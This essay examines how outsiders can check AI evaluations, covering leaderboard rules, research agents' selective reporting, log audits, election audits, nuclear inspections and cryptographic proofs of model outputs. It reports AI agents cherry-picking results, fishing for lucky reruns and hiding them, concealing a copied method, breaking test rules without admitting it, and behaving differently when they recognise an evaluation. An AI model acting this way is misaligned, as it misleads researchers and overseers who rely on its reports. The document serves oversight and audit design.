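By April 2026 the operators had added rules for models that join the leaderboard just before their public release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release the model within two weeks. If the tested and released versions differ, as Maverick's did, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

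The version in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets companies test several private variants. The operators share the results privately with the company, which may withdraw a variant before the test ends. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and its score appears on the leaderboard even if the company objects.

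The Arena's operators continue to correct its ratings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 they began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so the operators adjusted for both biases. In July they recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. They could likewise score every privately tested model using only votes cast after its release.

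Once a released model has enough new votes, its score is good evidence of how much Arena users like it. But the leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so a company that tests 27 variants and releases one still doesn't have to reveal the other 26 scores.

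## AI agents that write up their own experiments

A company that tests 27 private variants on the Arena decides which score readers will see. An AI agent that does research can itself choose which results to report, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. The agent takes a research question, plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper about the results. It shows readers the paper, but the full record is the log of everything it ran.

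### Twenty runs of a useless method

An agent can select its results without intending to deceive. It often works in a loop, changing a setting, training a model, measuring the score, and keeping the change if the score rises. When time runs out, it describes the version it kept.

Suppose the standard method answers 70% of test questions correctly, and the agent tries 20 versions of a new method that makes no difference. Each run's score varies by chance around 70%, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will on average score 1.87 points too high, so a paper that reports only that run will show an improvement from 70.0% to 71.9%. A reader who thinks it was the only run will calculate that luck would produce a gain this large just 3% of the time. But the chance that at least one of 20 useless runs passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

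Every sentence in the paper may be true. If the agent publishes its code and random seed, anyone who reruns the code will get 71.9% again, so reproducing the result doesn't expose the problem. Five runs with new seeds would probably expose it, because their average would be close to 70%, with a standard error of about 0.45 points.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to compare the 20 runs on one set of questions, the validation set, and then score the best run once on a separate test set. In this example, luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to the test set, so the best run's test score would average 70%. The safeguard fails if the agent sees the test scores before it chooses a run.

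### How two AI-scientist systems chose

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this failure in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can produce a machine-learning paper without human help. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that neither system could have seen before.

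The study used five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. A second version reversed the test scores and left the rest unchanged, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose among the candidates 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both versions.

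| System and test scores | Chose the best candidate by training and validation | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Test scores influenced both systems, and The AI Scientist v2 strongly so. The cause is their design, which gives the component that ranks experiments access to the test results. Scores seldom contradict each other so sharply in real projects, so the experiment doesn't show how much this inflates the results in a typical paper.

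The evidence that agents choose easy benchmarks is less clear. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under meaningless names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. A new method is likely to score higher on easy datasets, but the previous scores to beat were also highest there, so choosing them wouldn't necessarily make the method look better than its rivals.

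Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Because the researchers had shuffled the list, this was close to a random draw. In ordinary use, taking the first four would let whoever wrote the list decide which datasets were used.

Another experiment revealed a problem the researchers had not been looking for. They mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It got these scores by using only part of the supplied data or making up an easier dataset, not by training on the test data. Its papers did not always mention that it had done so.

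### Agents that look for significant results

Newer agents also select favourable analyses, at least when asked for an interesting result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no true effects and asked for a compelling finding. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent that ran independent tests and reported the best would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

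Some of the agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't restore the 5% rate because they had also decided which analyses to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that the ordinary guarantee no longer applies if an agent looks at the data, tries a few approaches and revises its plan, even if it isn't deliberately hunting for good results.

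An agent's conclusion can also be selective when its estimates are sound. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. With a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams', and Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the researchers told it to look for supporting results, that figure rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed.

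Claude Code had many estimates to choose from. Under the neutral prompt, it produced 53 per run on average, and about a fifth of all its estimates were significant in the direction the hypothesis predicted. Under the biased prompt, it left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict rather than loosening it. A reader who spot-checked the estimates would find nothing wrong, and would have to notice instead that the conclusion no longer followed from a rule the agent had set beforehand.

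### What the agents achieved and what they wrote

Epoch AI's test in October 2026 required a new idea as well as an analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with SDPO, a technique that human researchers had published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) and that neither model had seen. Earlier methods of this kind learn only from a score for each attempt, while SDPO also learns from feedback that explains a failure, such as an error message.

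On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until luck produced a better score, much like the agent in the 20-run example. But their transcripts show they recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the scores, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups gave long explanations of mechanisms that did little,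 and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

Later models, which were probably trained on the SDPO paper, did better but could still mislead. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't disclose that the method came from SDPO, although it had searched the code it was working on for "SDPO".

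Other agents have reported their failures candidly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original researchers graded the results on a conference's six-point scale, giving one agent's paper a 2 and the other's a 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer complained of bizarre methods and results that seemed to come from "post hoc choices".

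Yet when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected cherry-picking. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Five times, a subagent (a helper given part of the task by the main agent) misreported or made up its results, but the main agent caught the error each time. The reviewer may still have been right, since an agent can make choices after seeing the data without hiding anything.

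One instance of selective reporting remained in the final reports. The agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, and both reports cited the encouraging verdict of the most lenient one, although the others were far more negative.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. In Epoch AI's test, the same model tried to get high scores by luck. The task may explain the difference, because Epoch AI asked for a higher score, while a paper can report a failure. But with so few runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

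### Whether log checks are enough

Human researchers rarely record every analysis they try, and outsiders can't easily search a laboratory's notebooks. An agent works on a computer, which can easily save every command, result and discarded draft. A checker can then pick entries at random or have another AI system read the whole log.

Selective reporting should be easier to find in such a log than a false step is to find in a long proof. In the 20-run example, the paper omits 19 runs. A checker who opens one run at random has a 95% chance of finding an omitted run, and a checker who opens two is certain to find one. This works only if the log is complete, so the company must not be able to edit it before the checker chooses which runs to open.

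Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the logs and code helps in finding problems. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of problem in the two systems' projects, half of which contained the problem in question. The model read either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Problem | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
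|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| After-the-fact selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four kinds | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the check is still weak. If one paper in ten suffers from after-the-fact selection, only about 22% of the papers the auditor flags will have the problem, and so will about 5% of those it clears. A newer model might do better, but the test may have been easier than a real audit, because the researchers told the auditor which problem to look for and planted some of the examples themselves.

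People can read logs more carefully, but this takes a long time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing their agents' logs. A random draw quickly shows that an agent ran experiments it didn't report, but deciding whether it had a good reason to leave them out can require reading all the log entries around them.

Logs also don't always show why an agent did something. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five models sometimes broke the rules. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often wrote no reasoning about the violation, and when asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. The logs still recorded their actions, so a checker should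 rely more on what the agent ran than on its explanations.

A checker who finds a violation still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to estimate the longest software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives estimates ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270.

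A complete log of a test may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because a model's behaviour in a test it recognises is not a random sample of its behaviour elsewhere. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised evaluations and acted differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI models are getting harder to oversee in general. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, so those agents' candour may not be typical.

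### Rerunning the agent

A log shows what an agent did with one set of data, but not what it would have done if the results had come out differently. Gunsilius and colleagues test this by giving fresh copies of the agent the same prompt and random parts of the original data, and recording how often the copies choose the original analysis. Human researchers can't be rerun this way because their memory of the data can't be erased.

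If there is no real effect, a valid test gives a p-value of t or less with probability t. By Bayes' rule, once the agent has picked the analysis, that probability becomes λt, where

λ = P(agent picks the analysis | p-value is t or less) / P(agent picks the analysis).

If an agent would have picked the same analysis whatever the result, its λ is 1 and its p-value needs no correction. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the usual level. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%.

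Given data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked good, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. With the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it hasn't chosen its analysis based on the result is therefore a poor substitute for a rerun.

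The method needs many runs of the same agent, an accurate account of the analysis it performed, and a prompt that nobody has adjusted after seeing the results. If a researcher tries ten prompts and submits the most impressive paper, the reruns use only the prompt that produced it, so they can't reveal the other nine.

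## Letting outsiders draw from a sealed record: election audits and AI evaluation

A checker can trust a random draw from an agent's log only if the log is complete and the company couldn't edit it before the draw. Elections raise the same two concerns, because officials hold all the ballots and announce the result, and the losing side may not trust them. Statisticians designed the risk-limiting audit for this situation. Anyone can watch the draw and work out how strong the evidence is.

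### How a risk-limiting audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand. If the announced winner didn't win, the audit has a known maximum chance of missing the error, which *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) calls the risk limit. With a risk limit of 5%, an audit would confirm the result at most one time in 20 if the announced winner is wrong, which is different from the probability that a confirmed result is wrong.

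One common form, the comparison audit, runs as follows:

1. Officials store the paper ballots and publish a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains and where it is.
2. They publish the result and fix the machine's reading of every ballot, so that nobody can change one later.
3. Someone rolls dice in public to make a seed. Colorado uses 20 rolls of a ten-sided die, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018).
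4. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots. Anyone can run it and get the same list.
5. Officials fetch those ballots and compare each one with the machine's reading while observers watch.
6. If the risk of stopping is now within the limit, the audit ends. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and if the doubt remains they count them all by hand.

Suppose 100,000 people voted and the reported result is 51,000 to 49,000. If the reported winner didn't win, errors must account for the whole lead of 2,000 votes. A wrong reading can add at most two votes to the lead, by turning a vote for the loser into one for the winner. At least 1,000 readings, or 1%, must therefore be wrong. The chance that k random draws all miss them is at most 0.99^k, which first falls below 5% at k = 299. If 299 randomly drawn ballots all match their readings, the audit can stop.

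A random check works well here because a false result with this lead requires at least 1,000 faults, while a false proof can have far fewer. The check offers less protection when the lead is smaller, and if the lead is only a few votes, officials have to count nearly everything.

*SOBA* (2011) describes a comparison audit in detail and gives the initial sample size as ρ/μ, where μ is the lead divided by the number of ballots and ρ depends mainly on the risk limit. In the example, μ is 0.02 and ρ is about 6. Officials who expect a few harmless misreadings can start with a larger sample so that one mismatch doesn't force them to draw again.

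Some voting systems can't match a machine's reading to a particular paper ballot. Auditors then look only at the votes in the sample, and they need many more ballots. In the BRAVO method, they start with 1. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, they multiply by 1.1 for each sampled vote for the winner and by 0.9 for each vote for the loser, and they stop if the product reaches 20.

If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely, and their average is 1. The product then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts such a game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. Officials can therefore keep drawing until the audit passes without exceeding the 5% risk limit. With an ordinary 5% test, checking the result repeatedly as the sample grew would raise the risk well above 5%.

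The table gives sample sizes for a 5% risk limit when the reported result is right and the comparison audit finds no mismatches.

| Reported result | Lead in percentage points | Ballots in a comparison audit | Average ballots with BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 20 | 29 | about 150 |
| 55% to 45% | 10 | 59 | about 610 |
| 51% to 49% | 2 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 50.25% to 49.75% | 0.5 | 1,197 | about 240,000 |

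In the last row, BRAVO would need more draws on average than the 100,000 ballots in the example, so a full hand count would be quicker.

### Why the order matters

The dice are rolled after the manifest and the readings are final because anyone who knew the seed earlier could prepare for it. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* warns that an adversary could arrange the stacks of ballots so that the selected ones support a dishonest result. It suggests that when polling places run their own audits, each should roll its own dice after stacking its ballots. Someone who could still edit the machine's readings after the draw would have an even easier task, needing to correct only 299 of them.

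Officials must also roll the dice for only one seed. In the example, 299 draws miss all 1,000 wrong readings about 5% of the time, so an official who could secretly try 59 seeds would have a 95% chance of finding one that hides the errors. *SOBA* therefore says to select the seed only once and allows observers to contribute to it. Nobody can discard an unfavorable roll in front of witnesses, but a producer who uses Fiat–Shamir can retry in private.

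### Ballots that the manifest leaves out

The draw can't select ballots from a box that isn't on the manifest. If officials mislaid a box of 2,500 ballots, it could hold enough votes to overturn the lead of 2,000, yet all 299 sampled ballots would match. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits* notes that the most efficient methods are extremely sensitive to manifest errors. If the stated batch sizes are off by about as much as the lead, the guarantee can fail.

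*Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) assumes a correct manifest and suggests ballot accounting as one way to support that assumption. For instance, officials can compare the number of stored ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Because the sign-in sheets are a separate record, a missing box leaves a gap between the two totals. Making an accurate manifest can cost more than the sampling. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits* proposes using a cheaper manifest that may be somewhat inaccurate and including the resulting uncertainty in the risk limit.

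### Ballots that a machine printed

Even a complete set of ballots can misstate what voters chose. In some US polling places, voters make their choices on the screen of a ballot-marking device, which then prints the ballot. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that an audit of this paper can't confirm voters' choices. If someone hacks the devices to print votes for the wrong candidate, the count will match the paper and the audit will pass.

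Voters could catch this by reading the printout, but few read it closely. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a field study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks. Half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots, and the others looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, though each had 18 contests. Most people who looked over an unmarked copy of their ballot right after voting failed to notice that some contests were wrong or missing.

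*BMDs are not meaningfully auditable*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes what happens when a voter notices that a ballot-marking device (BMD) has printed the wrong name. The voter can ask for a new ballot but can't prove which name they touched. Officials can't tell whether the device changed the vote, the voter made a mistake or the complaint is false. If devices alter 1,000 of 100,000 ballots and 5% of the affected voters notice and report it, officials receive 50 complaints, scattered across many polling places, and have no evidence that would justify a new election.

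Appel and colleagues therefore propose two standards. A voting system is contestable if any fault that changes the outcome can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome. They conclude that the devices then available met neither standard.

Supporters reply that the devices help voters who need large text, headphones, button boxes or another language. The devices also prevent ambiguous marks and votes for too many candidates. One proposal for the security problem is to have testers vote on the machines during election day and compare the printouts with what they entered.

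*Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (2019) responds that truly ambiguous marks are very rare and that the scanners used with hand-marked ballots also catch missing or surplus votes. It also rejects the testing proposal, because malicious software could limit its changes to certain sessions, such as those using large text. Testers would therefore have to imitate the whole range of real voters, and random tests at a rate that seems adequate could miss all the affected sessions.

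Accessibility is a good reason to have some devices in every polling place, but a weaker reason to make everybody use them. If most voters mark their ballots by hand, a hacked device affects few votes and can change only very close results.

### Undeclared work in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors in Iraq worked from an incomplete list. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong with it. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the inspectors visited. They learned how large the programme was only after the war. More frequent checks of the declared material wouldn't have revealed the programme.

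In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements. Countries that accept it must describe more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider rights to visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, such as swabs from walls, which may carry traces of undeclared work. Like the sign-in sheets in an election, these traces don't depend on the declaration.

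### Sealing an AI developer's record

An AI company could let outsiders draw from its test results in much the same way. Suppose it has a million transcripts of a model's behaviour in safety tests. The company attaches a random number to each transcript and hashes the two together. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one string remains. The company publishes this string, called the commitment, before anyone rolls the dice.

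When the dice select a transcript, the company reveals it along with its random number and the 20 other hashes outsiders need to recompute the final string and compare it with the commitment. The random numbers stop outsiders from guessing the contents of transcripts that the company hasn't revealed.

If outsiders draw 299 transcripts, grade them reliably and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the million contain any. But if the company deleted 20,000 transcripts before it made the commitment, and all of them contained misbehaviour, the true share could be close to 3%. The commitment proves that nobody changed the record after a certain date, but the record could already have been incomplete or dishonest by then.

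Committing to new transcripts every day would leave less time for tampering. The company could also register each evaluation before running it, as drug companies register trials, stating the model, the questions and the number of attempts. Outsiders could then see if a result was missing. Registration doesn't stop a company from running the test privately first and registering it only if the model does well.

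To detect unregistered runs, outsiders need something like the sign-in sheets. They could compare the computing time in the data centre's records with the total for all the logged runs. A large gap would need explaining, though a few short tests could use too little time to be noticed. Someone other than the company would also have to keep or check the data centre's records.

### Proving that a model produced a score

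A commitment to a transcript doesn't show that the named model wrote it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) address this in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* with a short cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly on a secret input, here the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers).

The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, H(W). For each test question x, it publishes the model's answer and a proof that weights with that hash produce that answer from x. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score, and a company that invented its answers couldn't supply valid proofs. A user who later gets a suspicious answer from the service can challenge the company to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

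A proof takes a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest answering immediately and later proving only the answers that someone challenges. Random challenges then work like any other spot-check. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing it, provided the challenges come after the answers.

The proof shows that a model with these weights gets this score on these questions. A company with 27 private variants can score all 27 and publish a valid proof for the best one. South and colleagues use public test data, so the proof also can't rule out that the model was trained on the questions. Held-out questions address that problem separately.

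The company also decides how much of the result to reveal. It can publish every answer, or prove the overall accuracy and keep the answers private. South and colleagues point out that a single accuracy figure for face recognition can hide much better results for white and male faces. With the full set of answers, an outsider could check for this later, even if the company never intended the test to measure it.

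In 2024 the method was practical only for small models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried was a copy of GPT-2's design, and each generated token (a word or part of a word) needed its own proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that works on Meta's 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that preparing the model takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

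FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model. Proving still takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model. If customers challenged one request in 1,000, the proofs would add about 7% to the computing required. At that rate, the company that swaps models for 5% of requests would handle about 59,000 requests before the chance of catching it reached 95%.

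According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests independent evaluation as one use, since evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks tokens the same way, while commercial services normally use decimals and some randomness.

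Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. A failed match would therefore be weak evidence that a company had swapped models, unless the company had agreed to serve the whole-number version. A looser rule accepts some deviations, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest company to pass.

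The security proof also needs checking. Anthropic proved the protocol's main properties in Lean but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all agree. As with OpenAI's mathematics, someone has to read the formal statements. The fast checking program has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test proof.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

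Outsiders can also inspect material inside a company. METR has done this at Anthropic several times in 2026, with growing access. In the spring, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR could partly influence what it saw by asking questions, but Anthropic still wrote the answers.

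In August Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026), with some passages redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

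The internal version of the report contained examples, left out of the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall verdict did not change because it was based on the models' limited abilities, but that reason will become weaker as models improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so Anthropic chose everything they saw. They described their review as relatively lightweight. The report's examples of weak monitoring are credible, because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The absence of worse examples is much weaker evidence that none exist, since the reviewers couldn't search Anthropic's records for them.

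Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. A favourable review on these terms would be hard to interpret, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared. But this one was critical, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change before publication. The veto seems to have done little harm here, though readers can't tell what would have happened to a harsher review.

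METR had much wider access for its next review, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

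ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responding to METR's work on the speed-up. McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. The company wanted to protect commercial secrets and worried that the details would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgement of it, much as Easwaran's reader has to trust an author's list of bases.

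On 15 October Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that goes further, saying it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic also supplied them with company computers and office space and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

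People with that kind of access can look for tests that no report mentions, which is closer to what nuclear inspectors can do under the Additional Protocol than to reading a declaration. They could also pick logs at random instead of accepting the examples they are given. Outsiders could verify such a draw only if Anthropic first published a commitment to the logs and METR then generated the seed in public.
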